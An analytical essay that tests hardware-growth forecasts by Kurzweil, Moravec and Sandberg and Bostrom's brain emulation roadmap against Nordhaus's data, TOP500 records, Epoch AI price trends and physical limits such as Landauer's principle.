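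Kurzweil's and Moravec's dates appear to support each other. The two forecasts start from similar levels of computing power, if one calculation counts as one instruction. For 1998, Moravec put the machines available to AI researchers at 500 MIPS, and Kurzweil's formula gives about 800 MIPS per $1,000.

From there, Moravec needed 17.6 doublings to reach his estimate of the brain's computing power. If his "2020s" means 2025, each doubling would take about 1.5 years, so he in effect allowed for some slowdown from the yearly doubling of the late 1990s. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was higher and required about 24.6 doublings, seven more than Moravec's. His formula fits them into 26 years because it assumes faster growth, with each doubling taking just over a year.

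Swapping the two brain estimates moves the dates two decades apart. On Kurzweil's curve, computing equal to Moravec's estimate would have cost $1,000 by 2016. At Moravec's implied pace, computing equal to Kurzweil's estimate would reach that price in about 2037. The two forecasts therefore agree mostly by coincidence, and their agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident in either. Kurzweil and Moravec differed on both the brain's computing power and the rate of progress, and these differences happened to cancel in the 2020s. They don't cancel for later dates, because the difference in growth rates keeps compounding.

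### Whether progress has really accelerated

Nordhaus wrote the best independent history of computing costs. He collected data on 253 devices from 1850 to 2006 and compared their performance on similar tasks, with hand calculation as the baseline. His measure changes over the years from addition speed to modern benchmark programs, and linking these measures might have introduced errors. To check, he had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on his linked measure, so the linking seems to have introduced little error.

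Nordhaus estimated how fast the real cost of computing fell in each period. The halving times below are conversions of his continuous yearly rates.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (continuous rate) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
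| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The decline in computing costs has accelerated, but it does not look much like Kurzweil's smooth curve. Costs hardly fell before the Second World War, then suddenly began to fall very fast around 1944. The decline slowed for thirty years, sped up sharply in the mid-1980s, and may have slowed again after 1995, though that last change is not statistically significant.

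The forum post claimed that anyone who had used a plain exponential to forecast a decade ahead, at any time in the past century, would have been consistently wrong by a growing margin. Nordhaus's figures suggest that the error could go in either direction. A forecast made in 1965 by extending the previous decade's rate to 1985 would have overestimated progress by a factor of about 15, while one made the same way in 1985 would have underestimated progress over the next ten years by a factor of almost 200.

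The estimates disagree most about the years before World War II. Between 1900 and 1940, Kurzweil's formula rises about 6,000-fold, and Moravec reported a thousandfold gain. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, put the improvement over the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold. Part of the gap may come from how they counted costs, since Nordhaus included the cost of operating a machine, which for a mechanical calculator means paying a clerk. He considered the prices and speeds reasonably reliable for only 12 of his pre-1940 technologies, and estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. The few early calculators determine how strongly Kurzweil's line bends, and changing the bend can move his 2049 date by eight years even if the new line stays within a factor of three of the original throughout the twentieth century.

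Statistical tests on longer data series do reject a constant growth rate. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without adjusting for cost, using only the machines that set records. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the decrease in doubling times was statistically significant, even after allowing for errors that persist from year to year.

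But Nagy and colleagues could not tell what kind of acceleration it was. They tried a double exponential like Kurzweil's, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and two plain exponentials joined at a break. On a standard score that penalises extra constants, the joined exponentials did better than the hyperbola in five of six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to show which curve was best. Nagy and colleagues distrust the joined exponentials for forecasting, because if the rate changed once it could change again. The curves lie close together over the data, but they write that "the extrapolations diverge wildly".

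Evidence against a constant rate over the past century does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Nordhaus's table partly suggests that progress jumped in the 1940s and then continued at a roughly steady rate, faster than before. If that is right, a double exponential will fit the past data fairly well but greatly overestimate future progress.

Kurzweil argued that progress slows when one kind of hardware levels off and speeds up again when a new kind replaces it, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. On this account, the slow years around 1980 were a pause before the boom in personal computers, and the present could be another pause. This is possible, but the theory is hard to test because any slow decade can count as a pause. Because it allows pauses of ten years or more, it also cannot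 support a forecast for a particular year.

### Prices since 2023

Recent estimates of the doubling time are much longer than the 11 months or less that the formula gives for the 2020s. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

The figure for AI chips bought since 2023 is shorter, at 1.7 years, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that a switch to shorter numbers doesn't count as progress. On this measure, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Kurzweil's formula gives a rise of almost ninefold over the same period, so the gap between forecast and reality more than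 tripled in under three years. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, while the formula gives a factor of about 770.

In his 2025 talk, Kurzweil said that the price of information technology falls by 50% a year, which would double performance per dollar every year. Epoch's estimate of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar is slower, equivalent to a price fall of only 33% a year.

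The price also depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, but Epoch used the price Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and the price customers pay Nvidia for the GB300. Epoch's series ends in 2025 and uses a single price for almost every chip, so it would miss any later price rise caused by a memory shortage. A shortage would hurt Moravec's forecast more than Kurzweil's, because Moravec's required memory as well as speed.

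If recent rates of improvement continue from the hardware of 2023, $1,000 will buy the computing power of a human brain between about 2031 and 2043, 8 to 20 years later than Kurzweil originally predicted. It will buy the computing power of the whole human race between about 2087 and 2124, instead of 2049. The earliest dates are based on the sparse 8-bit speed of the RTX 4090 and a doubling time of 1.7 years, and the latest on the 32-bit speed of the RX 7600 and a doubling time of 2.46 years.

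## Supercomputer forecasts for brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) compares the hardware trend with a series of estimates of the brain's computing power that span 28 orders of magnitude, whereas Kurzweil and Moravec each used a single estimate. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Nobody knows how much detail such a model needs, so Sandberg and Bostrom worked out a separate date for each level of detail.

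### Levels of detail and their demands

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of brain emulation. Level 1 is a high-level program that reproduces what the brain does without modelling its cells, level 2 models only the connections between brain regions, and level 11 tracks quantum interactions between molecules. They give no computing demand for these three levels. For the other eight, they multiply the number of things to simulate by the operations each needs per time step and the number of time steps per second.

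At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments and tracks the voltages and currents in each. Each compartment needs about 1,000 operations per step, and the model takes 10,000 steps per simulated second, so the computer must do 10²² operations a second to simulate the brain in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer | Earliest year, commodity computer |
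|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within neurons | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
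| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The figure of 10¹⁸ for level 4 seems to be an arithmetic error. Its inputs are 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations per step and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹. Correcting this would move the supercomputer date from 2019 to 2022.

Large simulations of the time suggest that the estimated demands for levels 4 and 5 are about right. The roadmap lists a 2006 simulation of 22 million six-compartment neurons with 11 billion synapses. It ran at 11.5 trillion operations a second and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Scaling that up to 10¹⁵ synapses gives about 6 × 10²¹ operations a second, close to the figure for level 5. Scaling up a 2007 simulation with simpler neurons in the same way, using its machine's peak speed, gives about 2 × 10¹⁸, between the printed and corrected figures for level 4.

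At a 2007 workshop, most of the experts who contributed to the roadmap thought emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9.

### How the roadmap gets its dates

Sandberg and Bostrom measured growth by the time a quantity takes to rise tenfold, which is 3.32 doubling times. For supercomputers, they started from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of June 2008. It did 1.026 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost about $100 million, or roughly 10 million operations a second per dollar. They assumed this ratio would rise tenfold every 3.7 years, doubling every 1.1 years. From 1993 to 2008, that was the growth rate of the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

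Reaching 10¹⁸ from Roadrunner's speed takes a 975-fold increase, or 2.99 factors of ten. At 3.7 years per factor of ten, that takes 11 years, which gives 2019. The same calculation reproduces every other date in the supercomputer column.

The roadmap labels these as dates for a machine costing $1 million, but the arithmetic works only for $100 million. At $1 million, each date would be 7.4 years later, with 10¹⁸ reached in 2026 and 10⁴³ in 2118. The commodity dates are for $1 million, so part of the gap between the two columns exists because the supercomputer budget is 100 times larger.

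The commodity dates come from the prices and speeds of ordinary computers over several decades. Instructions per second per dollar had doubled every 1.7 years (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 1.8). Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that floating-point performance doubles slightly more slowly, every 1.9 years. But when they fitted the trend to separate 20-year periods, the doubling time for instructions ranged from 1.1 to 2.6 years. The narrow interval would put the last commodity date between 2191 and 2212, while the wider range would put it between 2128 and 2309. The wider range is the better guide, since a forecaster can't know which period the future will resemble.

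### Scoring the dates that have passed

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine on the TOP500 list to exceed one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. It reached 1.1 exaflops on Linpack, the list's standard benchmark, which times a computer on large systems of linear equations. That result appeared in the May 2022 list, about three years after the roadmap's date. HPE (2025), which built Frontier, reports that its machines led eight lists in a row up to November 2025.

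Another machine may have reached that level first without appearing on the TOP500 list. Cozma (2026) notes in *TOP500 at ISC'26* that China submitted no new machines for nine years before 2026.

Three years is a small error for an eleven-year forecast, but Frontier, at roughly $600 million (a little over $400 million in 2007 dollars), also cost far more than Roadrunner. At that price, the roadmap's formula gives 10¹⁸ by 2016, so at equal cost the forecast was almost six years too early.

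The shortfall has grown since Frontier appeared, when the forecast was too high by a factor of almost six. The fastest machine in 2026 is LineShine in Shenzhen, which TOP500 (2026) measured at 2.198 exaflops in June. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that it still led in November. For that date, four and a half years after Frontier appeared, the roadmap's formula gives about 97 exaflops for a $100 million machine, which is 44 times LineShine's measured speed.

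One forecast date for commodity hardware has also passed, and the forecast was too low. Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2023. That year, $1 million worth of RX 7600 graphics cards could do about 8 × 10¹⁶ at their peak 32-bit speed, 80 times as much, though this excludes the cost of the rest of the computer. Sandberg and Bostrom had noted that cheap graphics chips might improve their figures by several orders of magnitude if emulation software could run on them. So far, supercomputers have been slower than they forecast, and consumer hardware has been faster.

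Linpack may also overstate how well these machines would simulate a brain. It suits hardware that does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, whereas a brain model has to pass signals constantly between its parts. On HPCG, a benchmark that more closely resembles scientific software, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, 1% of its Linpack speed, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). El Capitan, the previous leader, also ran HPCG at about 1% of its Linpack speed, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025). If emulation software ran as inefficiently as HPCG, a machine would need to be about 45 times faster than LineShine to do 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.

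### The slowdown in the TOP500

Growth on the list slowed soon after Sandberg and Bostrom fitted their trend. Measured between endpoints, the record doubled every 1.4 years from Roadrunner in 2008 to Frontier in 2022, which suggests a milder slowdown at first than Koomey's figure of 2.3 years per doubling for the decade after 2009. The next doubling took four years. From June 2008 to November 2026, the record doubled every 1.7 years on average.

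The speed of the slowest machine on the list is probably a better measure of the general trend because it doesn't depend on one government's decision to buy a giant computer. It rose from 9 teraflops in June 2008 to 2,857 in November 2026, doubling every 2.2 years. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected it to double about every 1.2 years. Their formula gives about 450,000 teraflops for late 2026, nearly 160 times the actual speed.

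They warned that supercomputers were getting faster largely by adding processors, and that this could soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space. They also thought exponential growth was more likely to end because the market changed than because engineers ran out of ideas.

The market does seem to have contributed to the slowdown in 2026, though it probably can't explain why the slowdown began over a decade earlier. Only 27 machines were new to the November 2026 Top500 list, the fewest since the list began in 1993. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports the organisers' explanation that growth has shifted to AI data centres, whose owners are buying up scarce components.

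Those data centres contain far more computing power than anything on the list. ITPro cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest hold the equivalent of 2.1 million H100 chips. At the H100's 32-bit speed, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, slightly more than the roadmap's formula gives for one supercomputer in late 2026. Someone with access to all of this hardware might therefore reach the forecast level of computing on time, but that many H100s would cost around $65 billion at the price used in the Kurzweil comparison, about 650 times the budget that the roadmap assumed.

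### Recomputing the later dates

The roadmap's later dates can start from LineShine instead of Roadrunner. For level 5, the steps are:

1. The required rise is 10²² / (2.198 × 10¹⁸), or about 4,550-fold.
2. The base-2 logarithm of 4,550 is 12.15, so this takes 12.15 doublings.
3. At 2.2 years each, 12.15 doublings take 26.7 years.
4. Counting from November 2026, the date is 2053, instead of the roadmap's 2033.

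The table repeats this for each level above 4, using the growth rates of the fastest and slowest machines on the list since 2008 and a more cautious doubling time of 2.5 years.

| Level | Doublings needed from 2026 | Roadmap's date | Doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2.2 years | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 2033 | 2047 | 2053 | 2057 |
| 6 | 22.1 | 2044 | 2064 | 2075 | 2082 |
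| 7 | 25.4 | 2048 | 2070 | 2082 | 2090 |
| 8 | 28.8 | 2052 | 2075 | 2090 | 2098 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 2063 | 2092 | 2112 | 2123 |
| 10 | 81.9 | 2111 | 2166 | 2207 | 2231 |

In 2008, Roadrunner was 93 doublings short of 10⁴³. A forecaster who had assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years instead of 1.1 that year would have put the last date at 2240, a delay of 129 years. The same change would have delayed the 2019 date by only 14 years.

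Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. It is now borderline whether supercomputers will be fast enough by then. Slower growth also lengthens the wait between animal and human emulations. A mouse has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human, so the roadmap had computers becoming fast enough for a mouse brain 11 years before a human one. If computing speed doubles every 2.2 years instead, the gap is 22 years.

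The later rows depend on supercomputers continuing to improve for a very long time. The roadmap cites a 2004 study's estimate that the technology of the day would reach its limit between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations a second, mainly because of heat. Every level from 5 upwards needs more than that. Sandberg and Bostrom listed possible successors to semiconductors, from optical to molecular computing, but said that what would replace them was conjectural.

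### Level of detail or doubling time

The forecasts depend on two uncertain quantities, the level of detail an emulation needs and the doubling time of computing power. Computing demand differs by 7 orders of magnitude between levels 4 and 6, the range most workshop participants favoured, and by 25 orders between levels 4 and 10. These gaps stay the same however far ahead the forecast reaches, while the effect of the doubling time grows. The table shows how far apart two forecasts end up if they start from the same machine but use different doubling times.

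| Years ahead | Gap between doubling times of 1.1 and 2.5 years (orders of magnitude) | Gap between 1.7 and 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 15 | 5.7 |
| 200 | 31 | 11 |

With the wider range of doubling times, the level of detail matters more than the doubling time for the first 46 years if the level is between 4 and 6, and for the first 163 years if it could be anywhere from 4 to 10. With the narrower range, these periods lengthen to 124 and 441 years. For forecasts only a few decades ahead, learning how much detail a brain model needs would therefore help more than a better estimate of hardware growth. Once the level is fixed, the doubling time is the main source of uncertainty in the hardware date.

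The demand at a given level isn't settled either. An appendix to the roadmap estimates that simulating 10¹⁵ compartments, with standard equations for their voltages and currents, takes only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, nearly 10,000 times below the main table's figure for level 5. The appendix seems to have counted the operations for a single time step. Sandberg and Bostrom call their demand estimates "quite debatable" but argue that exact numbers are unnecessary, because a tenfold increase in demand adds only about 5 years to the date. At a doubling time of 2.2 years it adds 7.3, so an error in the demand estimate now shifts the date by more than they assumed.

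They described the roadmap as a first draft. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, says a group plans to publish a substantially revised edition.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Brain emulation requires scanning a brain and working out how to turn the scan into a working model, as well as fast enough computers. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to account for all three by simulating 100,000 random futures. For each future, the model draws a level of detail centred near level 5, a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a path for the price of computing, and dates for success in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives once the budget can buy enough computing and both scanning and neuroscience have succeeded.

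Sandberg fitted S-curves to random resamples of historical data on the price of computing. Assuming emulation eventually arrives, the median arrival date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. An earlier version that used Nordhaus's data gave a median of 2059.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to that earlier version in *Computing cost floor soon* on Overcoming Bias. In Sandberg's results, the S-curve brought the cost of computing close to its floor by about 2040, and Hanson saw no good reason to assume progress would end so early. The early floor clearly affected the results, since computing never became cheap enough for emulation in 51% of the futures based on Nordhaus's data.

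Sandberg accepted that physical limits don't obviously imply a minimum price, and in a later version he tried a plain exponential with no floor. The median date moved later, from 2064 to 2115, even though this model lets prices keep falling. A single exponential has to fit the slow decades as well as the fast ones, so it misses the faster progress after 2000, while an S-curve can follow that progress before levelling off. Sandberg could have fitted a steeper exponential to recent data alone, but he pointed out that choosing where the recent trend begins would let a forecaster justify almost any growth rate.

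Changing the shape of the curve moved the median by 51 years, while changing the dataset moved it by five. The model's forecasts of computing per dollar are even more uncertain than its forecasts of dates. With the S-curves, its 90% range for how much computing a dollar buys in 2100 covers 37 orders of magnitude, more than the gap in computing requirements between emulation levels 4 and 10.

The arrival dates look much more precise than that, partly because of Sandberg's assumptions. He kept most futures within about one level of detail of his central guess. Scanning or neuroscience arrived last in 43% of futures, and he chose the timing of both himself, with research starting at some point within 30 years. He wrote that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses.

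## When computing would reach its physical limits

Emulating a brain molecule by molecule would take about 10⁴³ operations a second. A trend line extended far enough reaches that figure, but physical limits may prevent computers from doing so. Physicists and engineers have worked out several such limits, some for ordinary chips and some for any possible machine. Even when a limit comes from exact physics, the date at which a trend would reach it depends on a fitted doubling time.

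### Landauer's principle and the year 2048

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Lloyd (2000) explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* why erasing a bit produces heat. The laws of mechanics never merge two different states of the world into one. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so the information about its earlier value must go somewhere else. Unless the computer just moves that information to another bit, it goes into the random motion of molecules and raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

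Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but this doesn't help on Earth, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. A computer can get close to the minimum only by erasing bits very slowly. Faster erasure takes extra energy, so a fast computer would stop improving somewhat short of Landauer's limit.

A widely repeated forecast combines this limit with the doubling time of 1.57 years that Koomey and colleagues found for energy efficiency. It assumes that computers in 2011 had reached one ten-millionth of the efficiency that Landauer's limit allows:

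1. Closing a gap of 10⁷ takes log₂(10⁷), or 23.3, doublings.
2. At 1.57 years each, they take 36.5 years.
3. Counting from 2011, computers reach the limit in about 2048.

Koomey and colleagues used another ceiling, from the physicist Richard Feynman, who estimated in 1985 that computers using electrons for switching could become 10¹¹ times more efficient. By their regressions, efficiency had since improved by a factor of 4 × 10⁴. That left a factor of 2.5 million, or 21.3 doublings, which at the same rate would take until about 2042. They fully expected the historical rate to continue in the coming years and thought engineers could beat it by making efficiency a priority.

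Their data already contained the slowdown after 2000, to a doubling every 2.6 years. Koomey found it later and attributed it to the end of Dennard scaling. AMD then gave him new data for 2008 to 2016, which fell almost exactly on the slower line. This is better evidence than the re-analysis alone, because he had fitted the line before he saw the new data.

At 2.6 years per doubling, the same 23.3 doublings take 60.5 years and end in about 2071. A later published version of the forecast gives about 2080, but it also starts from a different machine, the most efficient supercomputer of 2022. The 58 years from 2022 to 2080 allow 22.3 doublings at the same rate, so that machine must have been a factor of about five million below the limit. The trend from 2011 would have left only 19 doublings by 2022, so the new starting point was about ten times further from the limit than that trend implied.

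About 24 of the 32 years of delay come from the longer doubling time and 8 from the change of machine, or 23 and 9 if the change of machine is applied first. The change of machine has a small share because a tenfold gap is only 3.3 doublings.

Forecasts of when computers will reach Landauer's limit may differ only because they assume different numbers of erased bits per operation, even if the machines are equally efficient. The limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but engineers measure efficiency in arithmetic operations, so a forecaster has to decide how many bits an operation erases. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation. If each operation erases one bit, that is 240 million times the minimum, and efficiency doubling every 2.6 years would close the gap in about 2094. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the date is about 2068.

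Course notes from the University of Cambridge put mainstream chips of 2016 to 2018 about six orders of magnitude above the limit. Extrapolating from 2017, chips would reach the limit in 2048 with the old doubling time and in 2069 with the new one. These dates nearly match the forecasts from 2011, but only because the smaller gap offsets the later start.

Later estimates of the doubling time are close to Koomey's revised figure. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for graphics processors over the previous 15 years. A team including researchers from the University of Granada found 2.29 years for supercomputers, according to AlphaGalileo's *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*. At these rates, the 2011 gap of 10⁷ would close in 2074 and 2064, respectively.

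Some products have improved much faster. AMD reported in 2020 that its mobile processors had become 31.7 times as efficient in six years, a doubling every 1.2 years. Efficiency in typical use can improve quickly while engineers cut the power that idle machines waste. Once little idle power is left to cut, further gains have to come from efficiency at full load, which the physical limit constrains.

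### The limits of conventional chips

Landauer's limit assumes a perfect device. A real chip also has to keep its bits from flipping by accident, switch many transistors for each operation and send signals along wires. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a conventional chip could become if engineers optimised it only for efficiency. Conventional here means CMOS, today's standard circuits, in which electric charge represents digital data and each switch loses nearly all the energy it uses.

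They split the energy of one operation into two parts:

energy = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches. The rest is the energy used to charge wires, where C is the capacitance per metre, L is the length of wire charged with each switch and V is the supply voltage. The paper gives a range for the lowest value that each of these quantities could plausibly reach.

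| Quantity | Range | Ratio of energy at top and bottom of range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 33 |
| Switches per 4-bit operation, N | 30 to 3,000 | 100 |
| Wire capacitance, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | 10 |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 15 |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 36 |

The range for Q is about 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, mainly because a bit held by only the minimum energy would be too unreliable.

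For the low estimate of N, they began with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 to allow for a tighter layout. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch in a given cycle, which gives 30. For the high estimate, they assumed that control circuits multiply the count by ten and that few transistors stay idle.

Voltage matters because it is squared in the formula. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel out the savings. Ho and colleagues chose 0.1 volts as the lowest realistic value. Wires may be the hardest part of the problem to improve, because shrinking a chip hardly changes their capacitance per metre. Industry reports put it at about the same value in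 2022 as in 2007.

They then drew random values from these ranges many times and computed the energy for each draw. The central result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's figure, which is for 16-bit operations, they divided by 16, assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. The limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

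A 207-fold improvement requires 7.7 doublings. At 2.6 years per doubling, the H100's successors would reach it in 2042, about 30 years before the revised date for Landauer's limit.

| Ceiling and starting point | Doublings left | At 1.57 years | At 2.29 years | At 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, gap of 10⁷ in 2011 | 23.3 | 2048 | 2064 | 2071 |
| Feynman, gap of 2.5 million in 2009 | 21.3 | 2042 | 2058 | 2064 |
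| Conventional chips, gap of 207 in 2022 | 7.7 | 2034 | 2040 | 2042 |

The choice of doubling time moves the Landauer date by 23 years but the date for conventional chips by only 8, because conventional chips have fewer doublings left. Uncertainty about where the limit for conventional chips lies affects their date about as much as the choice of doubling time. The estimate of that limit has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. In their summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold. At 2.6 years per doubling, conventional chips would reach the limit between 2037 and 2048.

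Converting between number formats also adds some uncertainty. Halving the number of bits has typically doubled the speed of real chips, not quadrupled it, and the RTX 4090 follows this pattern. If energy also rises only in proportion to the number of bits, the room for improvement is about 830-fold, and the limit would be reached five years later.

Earlier predictions of limits for conventional chips have a poor record. *NMR Quantum Computation* (2000) cites an estimate that shrinking transistors would reach their ultimate limit by about 2012. In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Frank predicted that the technology of the day could do at most about 10 billion high-precision operations a second per watt. He gave no range of uncertainty, so Ho and colleagues could not tell whether later graphics processors contradicted his prediction.

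The industry's roadmap in the early 2000s projected that leakage, the current that flows through idle transistors, would soon account for most of a processor's power. Manufacturers then switched to FinFETs, transistors in which the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around it. With older transistors, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would draw about 520 watts from leakage alone. Ho and colleagues estimate that FinFETs cut this to about a hundredth of a watt.

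They allow for FinFETs, but an invention outside their definition could make their ceiling obsolete in the same way. They exclude circuits that recover their energy, analogue computing, optical links, carbon nanotubes and designs that merge memory with logic. Their 50% chance that progress will stop after a 207-fold improvement therefore applies only if the industry keeps its present kind of hardware.

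### What an energy ceiling does to other forecasts

A limit on operations per joule also limits operations per dollar, unless electricity becomes cheaper. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. Even if chips became free, doing the same work at the efficiency limit would cost about $15 in electricity. The total cost could fall by a factor of at most about 2,200, or 11 halvings. Epoch AI found that price-performance in machine-learning processors doubles every 2.07 years. At that rate, the cost would reach its limit in 23 years.

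Kurzweil forecast that in 2049, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10²⁶ calculations a second, which he estimated would equal the whole human race. At the limit for conventional chips, even with 4-bit arithmetic, such a machine would draw 43 gigawatts, and its electricity would cost $4.3 million an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine equal to one brain on the same estimate would need only about 4 watts. Conventional chips could therefore meet his target for a single brain, at least on energy use, but not his target for 2049.

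The same calculation gives an upper limit for the brain emulation roadmap. The table shows the power needed to emulate one brain in real time with 16-bit arithmetic, using Sandberg and Bostrom's demand estimates.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Power at the H100's efficiency | Power at the limit for conventional chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, voltages within neurons | 10²² | 7 gigawatts | 34 megawatts |
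| 6, small molecules | 10²⁵ | 7,000 gigawatts | 34 gigawatts |
| 8, protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 700,000 gigawatts | 3,400 gigawatts |
| 10, individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 7 × 10²¹ gigawatts | 3 × 10¹⁹ gigawatts |

At level 5, an emulation at the limit would need about as much power as a large data centre. Level 8 would need roughly all the electricity that the world now generates, and level 10 about 90 times the output of the Sun. Whatever the doubling time, the roadmap's dates for levels 8 and 10 therefore make sense only if some other kind of computer replaces conventional chips.

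### How reversible computing escapes Landauer's bound

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy use only for operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because anyone who sees the output can work out the input. AND does lose information, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

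In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible steps. A standard building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, X, Y and Z. It leaves X and Y unchanged and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts at 0, it ends as X AND Y, as in an ordinary AND gate, but no information is lost because the gate also keeps X and Y. Running the gate a second time restores all three original bits.

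Lloyd compares the energy to a loan. The circuit borrows it from a store such as a battery, uses it to perform the operation and then returns it. Engineers have built circuits that recover part of their energy in this way, and Lloyd reports that they give off considerably less heat than conventional ones.

Reversible computing faces large practical obstacles. Intermediate results take up memory until the computer undoes the steps that produced them, and a circuit that recovers its energy has to switch gradually. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rework their chips substantially so that signals arrive in step. Reversible logic doesn't guarantee an energy saving either, since a circuit can carry out a reversible operation and still waste energy. Even a reversible computer gives off some heat if it corrects its own errors, because it must discard the information about them,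 which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit.

The Cambridge notes suggested that such techniques might be in wide use "within a decade or perhaps two". Mainstream chips still discard their energy, but most of the second decade remains. If reversible computing becomes practical, 2048, 2071 and 2080 would no longer be final dates, because the machines used to calculate them would no longer be the best ones.

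### A one-kilogram computer

Some limits apply even to a computer that wastes no energy. Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could possibly run, and called this machine the "ultimate laptop".

His starting point is a result in quantum mechanics by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. To do anything, a bit has to change from one state into another that is fully distinguishable from it. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds for such a change, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most

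2E/πħ

operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors makes no difference, because each one slows down in proportion to its smaller share.

One kilogram can supply at most mc² of energy, or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Putting this into the formula gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd also calculated a limit on the machine's memory, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, from the largest possible entropy of a kilogram in a litre.

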